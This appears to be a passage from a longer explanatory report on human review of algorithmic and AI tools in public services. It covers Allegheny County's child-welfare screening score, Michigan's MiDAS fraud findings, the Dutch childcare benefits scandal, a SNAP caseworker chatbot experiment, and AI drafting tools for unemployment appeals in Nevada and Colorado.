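Cheng and colleagues asked whether overrides reduced or increased the tool's racial disparities. They compared the staff's decisions with a hypothetical policy of investigating every child who scored 15 or more. The county then told them their data contained errors and sent a corrected set, so the figures below come from *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022).

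| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Score alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The last row exaggerates the contrast, because the hypothetical policy would have investigated many more children in total. Fogliato and colleagues made a fairer comparison, in which the score alone selected as many cases as the staff did. Following the score alone would have meant investigating 66% of referrals involving a Black child and 51% of the rest, a gap of 15 points. When staff decided, the gap was nine points, the same as before the tool was introduced.

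Cheng and colleagues watched and interviewed 13 screeners and supervisors to learn why. Most said the tool scored families too high if they had often used public services. In one case, a family with a long record of using these services scored 20, the maximum, but the screener wanted to close the referral because the child was already in custody. Staff also complained that the tool ignored the allegation, even if the caller had reported that "Dad killed Mom in front of the kids".

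In Allegheny, Black families have more of this recorded history than white families, so discounting it narrows the racial gap even if nobody intends that. Some staff also said they allowed for racial bias in who gets reported. One described a white 15-year-old who needed nine root canals and whose dentist had not reported the case.

A smaller gap does not show that the decisions were more accurate. Cheng and colleagues first found that the score alone would have been right 4.5 percentage points more often than the staff. With the corrected data, the staff were right two points more often. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that they could no longer say which was more accurate. The accuracy measure was also weak, because it counted an investigation as correct if the child later entered foster care or was soon reported again. The original decision affects both outcomes, so this is another case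 of the selective labels problem.

Comparing the staff with the score alone also doesn't show how staff would decide without a tool, which matters most to a county choosing whether to adopt one. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, examined 79,725 referrals from 2010 to 2019. Before the tool, staff investigated referrals involving Black children about 11 percentage points more often than those involving white children. The tool reduced that gap by 3.3 points, mostly among high-risk referrals. It also reduced the gap in removals from home by 1.7 points, about half its original size.

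Fogliato and colleagues had found no change, but they had far fewer years of data. The newer estimate assumes that nothing else narrowed the gap at the same time, although the removal result held when compared with referrals that the tool could not affect. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan were also on the team that built the tool. If they are right, the staff narrowed the score's racial gap, and the score also narrowed the gap in the staff's own decisions.

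A randomised trial elsewhere gives stronger evidence that such scores can help. *Better Together?* (2025) found that giving workers access to a score reduced racial disparities in investigations of low-risk children. Injury-related hospital admissions also fell by 29%, although workers investigated no more families overall. Rittenhouse and colleagues suggest that the score freed screeners to focus on other parts of the allegation. They also note that only 4% of the children involved with the trial's agency were Black, so the result on race may not carry over to Allegheny, where half of the referrals involve a Black child.

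### The tool today

Allegheny County's web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes the tool as in use and its score as an estimate of a child's likelihood of "experiencing harm within two years". According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, the model now predicts whether a court will order the child's removal from home. Removal is a sign of harm, but it is also a decision by the system that the tool advises, and that system can miss harm or remove a child unnecessarily.

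The third version of the tool, introduced in 2019, hides the score in the cases where its recommendations are strongest. For the highest-risk referrals, screeners see a notice that the default is to investigate, and a supervisor must still approve any exception. For some low-risk referrals without young children, they see a notice that recommends closing the case, and they can reject that recommendation without approval.

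The Associated Press reported, in a story carried by WESA (2023), that several people had filed civil rights complaints about the tool and that Justice Department lawyers had urged them to do so. ABA Journal's *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?* describes complaints of discrimination against people with disabilities, made on behalf of three Allegheny families. The complaints do not appear to have led to a published finding.

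### Fraud findings without a reader in Michigan

The hotline staff could listen to a caller and open records, but in Michigan a computer system accused unemployed people of fraud, often without anyone looking at the case. The system led to false accusations against more than 20,000 people, according to Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, which is mainly about a newer tool for unemployment claims. Some of the accused faced fines of up to $100,000.

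The state's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched the system, called MiDAS, in October 2013. According to the claimants' account, which a federal appeals court set out in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), MiDAS compared claims with employers' records and other data. When it found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, often through an online account that the person had stopped checking after the benefits ended. A claimant who did not answer within ten days could automatically be found to have committed fraud. The penalty was up to four times the disputed amount, on top of repayment, and the state could take it from wages and tax refunds.

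Some of the discrepancies arose because the system could spread a person's earnings evenly over a quarter of the year, including weeks when the person had no job. Suppose someone earned $6,500 in the first half of a quarter, lost the job and then claimed benefits. Spread over 13 weeks, the earnings come to $500 a week, so the person appears to have worked while claiming. Anyone who checked the dates on the payslips would see the mistake. A claimant could owe $10,000 over $2,000 in disputed benefits.

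The agency later reviewed its fraud findings from the system's first two years. In an early review of 22,427 findings made by the computer alone, it judged about 93% wrong, which is the source of the figure of 20,000. A larger review in 2017 showed that 85% of 40,195 findings made by the computer alone were wrong, as were 44% of another 22,589 in which a person had played some part.

Staff checked some of the flags, and many false accusations still went out. The difference between 85% and 44% may overstate or understate how much they helped, because they may have handled different kinds of cases. The figures also can't be used to calculate what share of false flags staff caught, because the later reviews covered only findings of fraud and left out every flag an employee dismissed. Nor do the reviews show what information the employees had. Someone who saw only the discrepancy and an unanswered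 questionnaire would have had little reason to doubt the accusation.

The errors became known mainly because the accused challenged the findings. Claimants appealed, lawyers at legal clinics noticed the same pattern in case after case, and a group of claimants sued in federal court in 2015. The agency stopped issuing fully automated fraud findings that year. In 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a separate class action.

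### Dutch childcare benefits

The Dutch tax administration, which pays parents an allowance towards childcare, used a model to score applications for the risk of error or fraud. An official then manually reviewed the applications with the highest scores. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the model had used whether an applicant was a Dutch citizen as one of its indicators, and ruled that this was unlawful and discriminatory.

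According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the reviewing official received no information about why an application had scored high. The official had the application and could demand more documents from the parents, but could not see that nationality had helped to get it selected for review. An official who handled each file correctly would still have taken part in discrimination, because nationality had influenced which parents were checked.

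The law then made it easy to find fault. *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), the Dutch parliamentary inquiry's report of December 2020, describes an all-or-nothing rule. Parents who could not account for a small part of their costs could lose the whole allowance and have to repay it, sometimes tens of thousands of euros. Under such a rule, manual review is a weak test of the model. Suppose three in ten families have some gap in their paperwork. Officials who check 1,000 flagged families will find about 300 with a gap, even if the model picked them at random. Unless they also check unflagged families, they may take those 300 as proof that the model works.

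The model was only part of the scandal. Many families came under suspicion because investigators targeted the childminding agency they used, and officials stopped payments to whole groups of parents without assessing each one, so even a perfect model would not have protected these families. Parents could appeal, but human review at that stage also failed them for years, because the country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019.

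As in Michigan, the pressure came from outside the agency. Eva González Pérez, a lawyer for some of the parents, kept pursuing their cases, and in 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the harsh treatment of 232 families. Journalists and two members of parliament then uncovered much of the rest of the affair. The government resigned over it in January 2021.

An accused parent or claimant knows things that the reviewer doesn't, such as when a job ended or whether a childminder was paid. Asking that person is often the easiest way to test a flag, provided the question reaches them and the official reads the answer. Michigan's questionnaire looked like such a check, but the state treated a failure to reply as an admission of guilt.

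### Advice that matches a stereotype

The Dutch scandal also raised the suspicion that officials question a score less when it confirms what they already believe about a group. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested whether people follow advice more readily when it matches a stereotype, which they call selective adherence. In three experiments in the Netherlands, participants made a hypothetical decision about teachers' contracts. They received a prediction of how the teachers would perform and other information that gave them reason to doubt it. The researchers varied whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert.

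The first experiment, with 605 participants, found no automation bias, as people followed the algorithm no more readily than the expert. The second, with 904 participants, had the same result. It also varied whether the poor prediction concerned a teacher from an ethnic minority. Participants followed the advice more often when it matched the stereotype, and did so to a similar extent whether it came from the algorithm or the expert.

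The third experiment repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants, shortly after the childcare scandal had dominated the news. There was again no automation bias, and this time no selective adherence either. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result. Civil servants might also have been less prone to selective adherence all along, or the second experiment's finding might have been due to chance.

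The evidence for selective adherence is therefore weak, with one positive result in two tests and none among the people who make such decisions. The evidence against automation bias is more consistent but limited. These experiments compare an algorithm with an expert, so they show only that participants did not defer more to the algorithm. Participants may have relied too much on both, as in Gaube's experiment with relabelled medical advice.

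Evidence from real decisions is mixed. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite Alex Albright's 2019 study of bail in Kentucky, where judges overrode scores of low or moderate risk more often for Black defendants than for white ones. This pattern is consistent with selective adherence, although the judges may have had other reasons that the data did not record. In Allegheny, by contrast, Fogliato and colleagues found no clear sign that staff responded to the score differently depending on the child's race. Staff investigated Black children more often at the same score, but this was equally true before the tool was introduced.

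### Green's case against oversight policies

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that prescribe such oversight. He argues that they assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, though few policymakers have tested this and most of the evidence is against it. He also argues that the policies do harm, because they let an agency defend a faulty or contested algorithm by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. If the decision turns out badly, the agency and the company that sold the algorithm can blame that person.

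The second argument depends on the first. If reviewers did catch most errors, an agency would be right to cite a rule requiring review as a safeguard. The Dutch case supports Green on both points. The tax administration could truthfully say that officials reviewed the flagged applications, but those officials could not see what was wrong with the selection. The Michigan case supports him less directly, because most of its errors arose where nobody checked. Requiring a person to read each case might well have prevented some of those errors, if that person had seen the payslips.

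Green would replace this reliance on individual reviewers with what he calls institutional oversight. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that particular decision and produce evidence that any planned human oversight would work. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process, and the agency could go ahead only with approval. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, by contrast, does not require evidence that oversight works.

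The Allegheny case partly counters Green's first claim. In real, high-stakes cases, staff gave families with wrongly low scores at least as much attention as their correct scores called for. But unlike many reviewers, they had information the model did not use, had practice in deciding without it, and formed a view before they saw the score. An agency that gives its reviewers a flag and little information about the case cannot assume they will do as well, and under Green's requirement for evidence it would have to check.

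The county had also done part of what he proposes. By its own account, it consulted the community and commissioned an ethical review and independent evaluations. It disclosed the fault and gave researchers the data to study it, which De-Arteaga and colleagues call uncommon. But advance approval could not have caught the fault, because it arose in live database queries after the launch. To catch it sooner, the county would have had to recalculate a sample of scores from the original records each month and compare them with those shown on screen.

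## Food-benefit caseworkers given chatbot answers of known accuracy

In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) showed caseworkers chatbot answers that were right between 53% and 100% of the time. They set the error rate themselves, whereas the wrong scores in Allegheny were an accident, and researchers had to work out afterwards which ones were wrong. Gosciak and colleagues also gave other caseworkers the same questions with no chatbot, so they could tell whether the suggestions helped at all, which Beck's experiment with company reports could not show.

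The 125 participants worked for nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles that help people apply for benefits such as food stamps, officially the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP). Government staff decide who qualifies, and they usually specialise in a few programmes, while a nonprofit caseworker may have to advise on a dozen or more.

Each participant answered 45 multiple-choice questions about California's version of SNAP. The researchers had GPT-4 draft the questions, based on errors that government offices commonly make, and had auditors of SNAP cases confirm the answers. A card beside each question gave facts about the client. One question was whether a client could deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment, which was allowed only if the client was over 60 or had a disability.

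Thirty-one participants saw only the question and the card, and 94 also saw a suggestion that appeared gradually, as if a chatbot were typing it. The researchers generated these suggestions in advance with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. For each question, they kept the most helpful correct answer and, if the models produced one, the most plausible wrong answer.

The suggestions cited no sources, and the researchers asked participants not to use Google or other tools. Caseworkers could therefore check a suggestion only against the card and what they already knew. In their normal work, 63% of the participants used Google at least once a day.

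### Scores with and without suggestions

Caseworkers without suggestions answered 49% of the questions correctly, compared with the 20% to 25% expected from guessing. The questions were meant to be hard, and participants said only about half resembled their daily work. The last column of the table follows from the number of wrong suggestions each group saw.

| Chatbot accuracy | Caseworkers | Average score | Score from copying every suggestion |
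|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 31 | 49% | – |
| 53–73% | 26 | 57% | 63% |
| 80–93% | 17 | 73% | 87% |
| 96–100% | 51 | 76% | 98% |

Even the worst chatbots helped caseworkers on average, but all three groups would have done better by copying the chatbot's answers. Caseworkers answered correctly 79% of the time after a correct suggestion and 18.5% of the time after a wrong one. According to the error formula in the first section, reviewers with these rates improve on a chatbot only if it is wrong more than half the time. None of the chatbots in the experiment was wrong that often.

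This result applies to caseworkers reviewing from memory. Caseworkers who could open a policy manual would probably have scored higher on their own and might have caught more of the wrong suggestions.

About 37% of participants failed an attention check, a question in the middle of the test that told them to pick an answer they would not otherwise choose. Gosciak and colleagues kept them in the main results because caseworkers also have competing demands on their attention at work. The results change little without them. Participants who passed the check scored 50% without suggestions and 77% with the best chatbots.

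The suggestions saved no time. Caseworkers took about 37 seconds per question with them and 38 without, even though they didn't have to type a question to the chatbot or reword it. They also reported about the same mental effort either way.

### How accurate a chatbot has to be

A chatbot helps on average if its correct suggestions add more right answers than its wrong ones take away. Let *a* be caseworkers' accuracy without suggestions, *r* their accuracy after a correct suggestion and *w* their accuracy after a wrong one. If the chatbot is right in a share *p* of cases, caseworkers who use it will be right in this share:

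*pr* + (1 − *p*)*w*

This is greater than *a* when *p* is greater than

(*a* − *w*) / (*r* − *w*)

The result is the break-even point, the accuracy at which the chatbot becomes worth having. It is higher for caseworkers who already know more, because wrong suggestions can hurt their answers more and correct ones can improve them less.

Gosciak and colleagues report the three accuracies for the 35 questions that at least some participants saw with a wrong suggestion. They classed each question as easy, medium or hard based on how well the caseworkers without suggestions had answered it.

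| Questions | No suggestion | After a wrong suggestion | After a correct suggestion | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 35 | 38.0% | 18.5% | 72.9% | 36% |
| 4 easy | 75.0% | 29.7% | 85.4% | 81% |
| 11 medium | 53.9% | 22.2% | 79.1% | 56% |
| 20 hard | 22.4% | 13.2% | 67.7% | 17% |

Even a chatbot that is right one time in five would help caseworkers slightly on hard questions, because those who follow it would mostly have been wrong without it. But a chatbot that is right three times in four does harm on easy questions, which caseworkers more often get right on their own.

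The 81% comes from only four questions, so it could easily be far from the true value. Sorting questions by how well caseworkers did on them also exaggerates the difference between easy and hard questions. On average, only about 16 caseworkers answered each question without suggestions, so some questions will have counted as easy or hard just because those caseworkers happened to do well or badly. The true break-even point is probably somewhat lower than 81% for easy questions and higher than 17% for hard ones.

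The overall figure of 36% is too low for the test as a whole, because the 35 questions were harder than the rest. Across the full sets of 45 questions, Gosciak and colleagues estimate that each extra percentage point of chatbot accuracy added 0.57 points to caseworkers' scores. On that trend, a chatbot with about 48% accuracy would neither raise nor lower scores. Every chatbot in the experiment was right at least 53% of the time, so both figures depend on caseworkers responding in the same way to a less accurate one.

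To use the calculation, an office needs to know the chatbot's accuracy on each kind of question, because a chatbot that is 85% accurate overall could be much less accurate on the questions staff already answer well. That seems unlikely here, since the researchers had usable wrong answers for only four easy questions, which suggests that the models seldom got easy questions wrong. The office also needs to know how accurate its staff are without the chatbot, and few offices will have tested that.

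Four questions, like the one about travel costs, had answers that depended on the client's circumstances, and these were especially difficult to review. Caseworkers got them right 33% of the time without a suggestion and 7% of the time after a wrong suggestion. The client's age was on the screen, but only caseworkers who knew that the rule depended on age could use it.

### Why agreement did not follow quality

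At the end of the test, caseworkers estimated how often the chatbot had been right. Their estimates were almost unrelated to its actual accuracy, with a correlation of 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. They also agreed with more accurate chatbots about as often as with less accurate ones, and this didn't change noticeably during the test.

Caseworkers who can't look anything up can judge a chatbot mainly by how often it contradicts their own answers, which was a poor guide here. Caseworkers were wrong about half the time, so even a perfect chatbot would contradict a typical caseworker on about 23 of the 45 questions. The worst chatbot would do so on about 27, if the caseworker's mistakes were spread evenly across the wrong options. A difference of four is hard to notice, and a caseworker can't tell from a contradiction alone which answer is wrong. The researchers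 had also picked the most plausible wrong answers, so caseworkers could seldom have spotted them from the wording.

A caseworker's habit of agreeing with the chatbot was a better predictor of whether they would agree again. For each percentage point increase in their agreement rate so far, the chance of agreeing on the next question rose by 0.7 percentage points. Some caseworkers accepted most suggestions and others were more selective, whichever chatbot they had.

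Caseworkers who thought the chatbot was more accurate also scored higher, but probably not because they were good at judging its accuracy. Copying the answers of any chatbot in the experiment beat the unaided score, so people who trusted the chatbot more did better even if they had no idea how accurate it was. With a chatbot below the break-even point, the same trust would have lowered their scores.

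### Why the gains levelled off

Chatbots in the middle group averaged 87% accuracy and those in the best group averaged 98%, but caseworkers' scores rose only from 73% with the middle group to 76% with the best. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau" and attribute it to a lack of trust.

Much of this result follows from the fact that caseworkers' agreement with suggestions didn't depend on how accurate the chatbot was. If caseworkers are right 79% of the time after a correct suggestion, their average cannot exceed 79% even with a perfect chatbot. Replacing a wrong suggestion with a correct one raises their chance of a right answer from 18.5% to 79%, so each replacement adds only about 0.6 correct answers on average. If these two rates had held exactly in all three groups, caseworkers would have scored 56%, 71% and 77%. They actually scored 57%, 73% and 76%.

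The caseworkers' scores could also have risen steadily, but more slowly than the chatbot's accuracy. The middle group had only 17 people, so the extra flattening at the top could be due to chance. Either way, the gap between the caseworkers and the chatbot widened from six points with the worst chatbots to 22 with the best.

Lack of trust doesn't seem to fully explain why caseworkers rejected correct answers. On average, participants thought the chatbot was right 76% of the time, and three quarters of them called it very or extremely helpful. Yet on hard questions, those with a chatbot that was always right still got only 65% right, while caseworkers without suggestions did no better than guessing. Some may have been so sure of a common misunderstanding of the rules that they rejected the chatbot's answer even though they trusted it in general.

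Gosciak and colleagues suggest telling users how accurate the chatbot is. That should lead caseworkers to copy its answers more often, which would have raised scores here, but it would not help them recognise a wrong answer. Warnings about errors might make people reject more correct answers. The researchers also raise the possibility that caseworkers should not use a chatbot for the questions that matter most to a client, such as whether the client is eligible.

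### Nava's chatbot in use

The experiment imitated a real chatbot built by Nava, a company that develops technology for public services and employs one of the researchers. Nava's *Introducing our pilot with Imagine LA* (2025) describes adding the chatbot to Benefit Navigator, a web tool with information on nearly 40 benefit programmes and tax credits. The chatbot is retrieval-based and draws on documents that staff have picked by hand.

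Gosciak and colleagues tested it on all 89 questions from the experiment. It answered 85% correctly when given answer options and 76% when it had to write its own answer, as it would for a caseworker. In many of the additional failures, it focused on a minor detail and did not answer the question. These failures may do less harm than the plausible errors in the experiment, because a caseworker can see that the question hasn't been answered. Based on the trend described above, caseworkers with a chatbot that is right 76% of the time would score about 65%, 16 percentage points higher than without one.

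In the 14-week pilot, 61 caseworkers at six organisations had access to the chatbot. Chen, Esposito and colleagues report in *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers* that about 65% of the caseworkers used it, sending an average of 14 prompts each, or roughly one a week. Use declined over time. It was higher at sites where staff took part in training and managers kept encouraging them, and at sites that handled clients quickly instead of working with them for months.

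Nava's *Learning how caseworkers use our AI-powered chatbot* (2025) lists reasons why caseworkers stopped using the chatbot or never started. Some needed it only once or twice a month and forgot it was there. Others preferred official websites or felt that they already knew the answer. The experiment suggests that those who did know the answer were sensible not to use the chatbot, since wrong suggestions did the most damage on questions that caseworkers could answer themselves.

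Chen and colleagues estimate that the chatbot improves caseworkers' accuracy by an average of 40%. The estimate comes from the experiment, not the pilot, and reflects a rise in scores from 49% to 70% across all the simulated chatbots. More than half of the participants who received suggestions got them from simulated chatbots with at least 96% accuracy, well above that of Nava's own chatbot. Chen and colleagues also say that such tools particularly help newer staff, but scores in the experiment were only weakly related to years of experience.

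Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*, a library entry for the full evaluation, says the tool reduced the effort of learning the rules. But Chen and colleagues call the pilot's evidence on this promising but inconclusive, because the sample was small and many caseworkers did not answer the final survey.

### Did caseworkers open the sources?

Nava's chatbot shows quotations from the policy documents below each answer, with links to the originals, so caseworkers can check the answer against them. The experiment left these out. Nava's *Building a trustworthy AI chatbot* explains that the language model writes a plain-language summary and indicates which paragraphs it used, and ordinary software then copies those paragraphs from the source. In Route Fifty's *Los Angeles turns to AI to give public benefits enrollment a boost* (2025), Nava's Diana Griffin says the citations "are not touched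 by the LLM".

This should prevent invented quotations, but the chatbot could still misstate a real quotation or cite a rule that doesn't apply to the client. To catch those errors, the caseworker has to read the quotation and compare it with the client's circumstances. That is quick if the quotation is under the answer and contains the relevant rule. If an exception is on another page, the caseworker has to open the document and find it.

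The published summary of the pilot gives no figure for how often caseworkers opened the sources. Caseworkers said in interviews that they liked seeing where an answer came from, and Nava reports that they trusted the chatbot more than a Google search partly because it showed its sources, but neither finding is evidence that they checked those sources. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) notes that people often don't verify sources offered as links. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), however, showing people retrieved passages helped them check answers faster.

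The effect of citations depends on whether caseworkers read the sources or only trust the chatbot more. Suppose a chatbot is right 80% of the time and caseworkers respond to it as they did in the experiment. Out of 1,000 answers, they would get about 170 wrong after a correct suggestion and 163 wrong after an incorrect one. Citations that only made them trust the chatbot more would reduce the first number and increase the second, while reading the sources could reduce both.

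Gosciak and colleagues say they are testing whether citations improve caseworkers' accuracy, but they do not appear to have published the results yet. Such a study would need to record who opened the sources, and include some wrong answers whose citations look relevant, to distinguish caseworkers who check the citations from those who simply trust answers that have them.

Caseworkers in the pilot could also rate an answer with a thumbs up or down and add a comment, which Nava's staff then reviewed. This form of delayed validation takes little effort and can reveal errors that caseworkers notice. One comment in an example from Nava reads "policy is out-of-date". But the ratings can't measure how accurate the chatbot is, because caseworkers in the experiment could not judge its accuracy.

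Caseworkers who were reluctant to use the tool also worried about outdated rules, and they asked for a "last updated" date on every answer. A federal law passed in 2025, for example, removed many refugees and asylum recipients from SNAP. If the chatbot quoted a manual from before that change, a caseworker who opened the link would find the same outdated rule there.

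## Draft rulings and questions for unemployment claims in Nevada and Colorado

Caseworkers could ignore Nava's chatbot and look up the rule themselves. Nevada's employment agency commissioned a tool, built by Google, that drafts the entire ruling when someone appeals a decision on unemployment benefits. A state employee then checks the draft and signs it. Colorado tried AI at an earlier stage, to draft questions for claimants and employers, and ran a randomised trial to test whether it helped.

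### From hearing to signed ruling

In Nevada, a state employee called an appeals referee hears each appeal by video. Both sides give evidence, and the referee has 30 days to issue a written decision. The state's Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation (DETR) started working with Google in 2023 on a tool to write that decision.

According to Gizmodo's *Google’s AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits*, the tool takes in the hearing transcript and the documents submitted as evidence, searches a database of Nevada unemployment law and past appeals, and drafts a decision to approve, deny or modify the claim. If the referee agrees with the draft, they sign and issue it. Otherwise they revise it, and DETR investigates the discrepancy.

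The referee has more information to check the draft against than most of the reviewers described so far. They heard the testimony, and they can open the transcript, the documents and the sections of law that the draft cites. They are in a similar position to a clinician checking an AI scribe's note of a consultation, but they must also judge whether the law supports the conclusion.

### Tests on old appeals

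DETR tested the tool on appeals that referees had already decided. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reports that the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and did not gather information from all the documents. DETR's director, Christopher Sewell, said the agency had fixed both problems, but that teaching the tool to rule accurately was taking "a lot longer than we thought".

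A referee can catch a wrong citation by reading the cited section. An overlooked document is harder to catch, because the referee has to remember it or go through the whole file.

The contract required a 90% success rate, meaning state workers had to judge nine in ten decisions correct. DETR wanted the true rate to be slightly higher. It is unclear whether a draft counted as correct if it reached the right outcome under the wrong law, and whether the workers decided each case before reading the draft. If they read the draft first, automation bias could have raised the score. The original rulings offer an independent comparison, but a tool that matched them perfectly would also repeat the referees' mistakes.

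An overall rate can also hide poor results in difficult cases. Suppose the tool gets 97% of 800 simple appeals right but only 62% of 200 complex ones. Its overall rate would be 90%, which would still meet the standard.

### What has happened since March 2026

In March 2026, DETR planned to start using the tool within weeks and had spent about $1.1 million of the project's $2.6 million total price. Bryan Driscoll, a human resources consultant, later wrote in *Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion column in The Nevada Independent, that DETR had rolled out the tool. He gives no results from live use, and DETR does not appear to have published any. Data on how often and why referees change the drafts would be especially useful.

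Nevada DETR's 2025 award entry, *Transforming Public Service*, had already claimed that the tool cut decision times by up to 75% and significantly improved consistency, but it did not explain how the agency measured either. Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025) also described the tool as already in use, and linked it to the near-disappearance of a backlog of appeals. These accounts may describe tests or limited early use; otherwise, they are hard to reconcile with the reports of March 2026.

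The tool cannot have caused most of the fall in the backlog. By September 2024, months before the tool's launch, the number of waiting appeals had dropped from more than 40,000 to fewer than 5,000, according to Sewell.

### Five minutes, plus the review

In June 2024, Carl Stanfield, who runs DETR's information technology, said that a referee took an average of three hours to review a hearing and write the decision, while the AI could issue a ruling within five minutes (The Nevada Independent, *Nevada agencies eye artificial intelligence to speed jobless claims, DMV queries*). He was comparing a finished decision with an unchecked draft.

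In 2025 Stanfield estimated the referee's check at three to five minutes. By March 2026, the agency estimated it at 10 to 30 minutes, compared with from 10 minutes to several hours to produce a decision without AI. The table uses the 2026 estimates and assumes that only the simplest case gets the shortest review.

| Time without AI | AI draft | Review | Total with AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
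| 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 10 minutes | 15 minutes | −5 minutes |
| 35 minutes | 5 minutes | 30 minutes | 35 minutes | none |
| 1 hour | 5 minutes | 30 minutes | 35 minutes | 25 minutes |
| 3 hours | 5 minutes | 30 minutes | 35 minutes | 2 hours 25 minutes |

A referee can do other work while the tool writes, so the staff time saved is up to five minutes more than each row shows. Even with those extra minutes, the tool neither saves nor adds staff time on the simplest cases, and nearly all of the benefit comes from long cases.

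Long cases are also the least likely to get an adequate review in 30 minutes. Stanfield told Route Fifty that a hearing can last five hours. If people speak at about 150 words a minute, the transcript will run to 45,000 words and take around three hours to read. A referee with half an hour must rely on memory, notes and whichever passages seem worth looking up.

A careful check could still save time. Suppose a referee spends three hours on a case, with an hour for rereading the record, half an hour for finding the law and 90 minutes for writing. With a draft, the referee might still spend an hour rereading the full record, but only ten minutes checking the cited law and 20 correcting the text. That would halve the time to 90 minutes. To finish in 30 minutes, the referee would have to skip most of the rereading.

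The tool is therefore best suited to cases with a short record and a long decision, such as an appeal with few disputed facts but several legal rules to work through. In an appeal with many witnesses and conflicting accounts, some of the seemingly larger time saving would come from skipping part of the check.

DETR could protect against this by having referees write down the outcome and their main reasons straight after the hearing, before they open the draft. That would take only a few minutes and give them an independent decision to compare with the tool's. It would also help the agency measure errors, since it can investigate only the discrepancies that referees notice.

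### Delay against error

The state mainly argues that delay harms people too. An unemployed person may be unable to pay rent while waiting for an appeal, and Stanfield says the agency can't simply add staff because few people know this area of law well enough. He also says the tool can help train referees by finding provisions they have never seen, which they then verify. However, a referee who doesn't know a provision is less able to judge whether the tool has applied it correctly. The food-benefit caseworkers had the same difficulty.

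Morgan Shah of Nevada Legal Services, which represents claimants, told Gizmodo that the agency will get the time savings it wants only "if the review is very cursory". The arithmetic supports this for the simplest appeals and the longest hearings, but less so for cases where most of the work is writing. Driscoll sees a related problem with incentives, because in a process built for speed, a referee who keeps rejecting drafts becomes the bottleneck. State senator Skip Daly expects reviewers to become less vigilant: "You get used to it, and then you get comfortable with it." These are predictions, since nobody appears to have measured how many wrong drafts the referees catch.

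Elizabeth Carmona, also of Nevada Legal Services, raises a more serious problem. If the tool invents a fact and the referee signs the draft, a court may be unable to overturn the ruling, because it cannot substitute its own judgment on questions of fact. Appeals bring other errors in the benefit system to light, as they did with Michigan's false fraud findings, so an error made in the appeal itself has fewer chances of being corrected.

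Other objections would remain even if the tool were accurate. State senator Dina Neal objects that it can be used without claimants' consent. David Colborne, an IT manager who does not oppose AI in appeals, argues in The Nevada Independent's *You're mad at policy, not AI* that faster software will not improve outcomes while thousands of pages of rigid rules stay in place. Faster software may not change who wins, but claimants who win are still better off winning sooner.

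### Questions instead of rulings in Colorado

Magesh and colleagues ran the Colorado trial with the state's labour department and the US Department of Labor. It concerned the first decision on a claim, for which an adjudicator compares the worker's and the employer's accounts of why the job ended. If the accounts conflict or lack detail, the adjudicator sends follow-up questions, and the exchange can take weeks.

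The researchers built a tool to draft those questions. One language model reads the claim and suggests topics, such as an "accusation of falling asleep on night shift". The adjudicator picks topics and can add instructions. A second model then writes questions, which the adjudicator can edit, delete or add to. Both are small open models that the team trained on the work of experienced adjudicators. The team ran them inside the state's secure system to protect claimants' data.

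A poor question does less damage than a poor ruling. It may waste a claimant's time or fail to bring out an important fact, but the adjudicator still has to decide the claim after reading the answers.

Eight adjudicators produced 788 drafts for past claims in which the worker had quit. They used the tool in alternate weeks and were randomly assigned to start with or without it. Each claim went to four adjudicators, two with the tool and two without, so the researchers could compare drafts for the same claim.

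Six senior managers and quality staff then compared the questionnaires in pairs, without knowing who or what had written them. They rated which would be better to send to a real person, on a five-point scale from strong preference for one to strong preference for the other. Their 1,598 comparisons covered four kinds of questionnaire: those adjudicators wrote with the tool, those they wrote without it, unedited drafts from the model, and those the state had sent when it first handled the claims.

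All eight adjudicators called the tool very or somewhat useful, and six said they would use it regularly. Half believed it had saved them time, but the average saving was only four seconds per claim, which could easily be due to chance. The tool seemed to speed up some cases that were already quick, while in complex ones editing the draft took as long as writing one would have.

The adjudicators did review the drafts, using the model's questions unchanged 22% of the time and discarding them entirely 1% of the time. The quality staff clearly preferred the edited versions to the model's own, so the edits were substantive. Magesh and colleagues conclude that there was little sign of over- or underreliance. That is reasonable for the questions the adjudicators could see, but the trial included no planted errors, so it could not measure how often adjudicators catch them. An edited draft also doesn't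 show that the adjudicator noticed a question missing from the model's version.

### Why the choice of comparison changed the verdict

| Comparison | Preferred the first | Preferred the second |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone or the questionnaire the state had sent | 54% | 31% |
| Adjudicators without the tool or the questionnaire the state had sent | 56% | 26% |
| Adjudicators with the tool or adjudicators without it | no clear difference | no clear difference |

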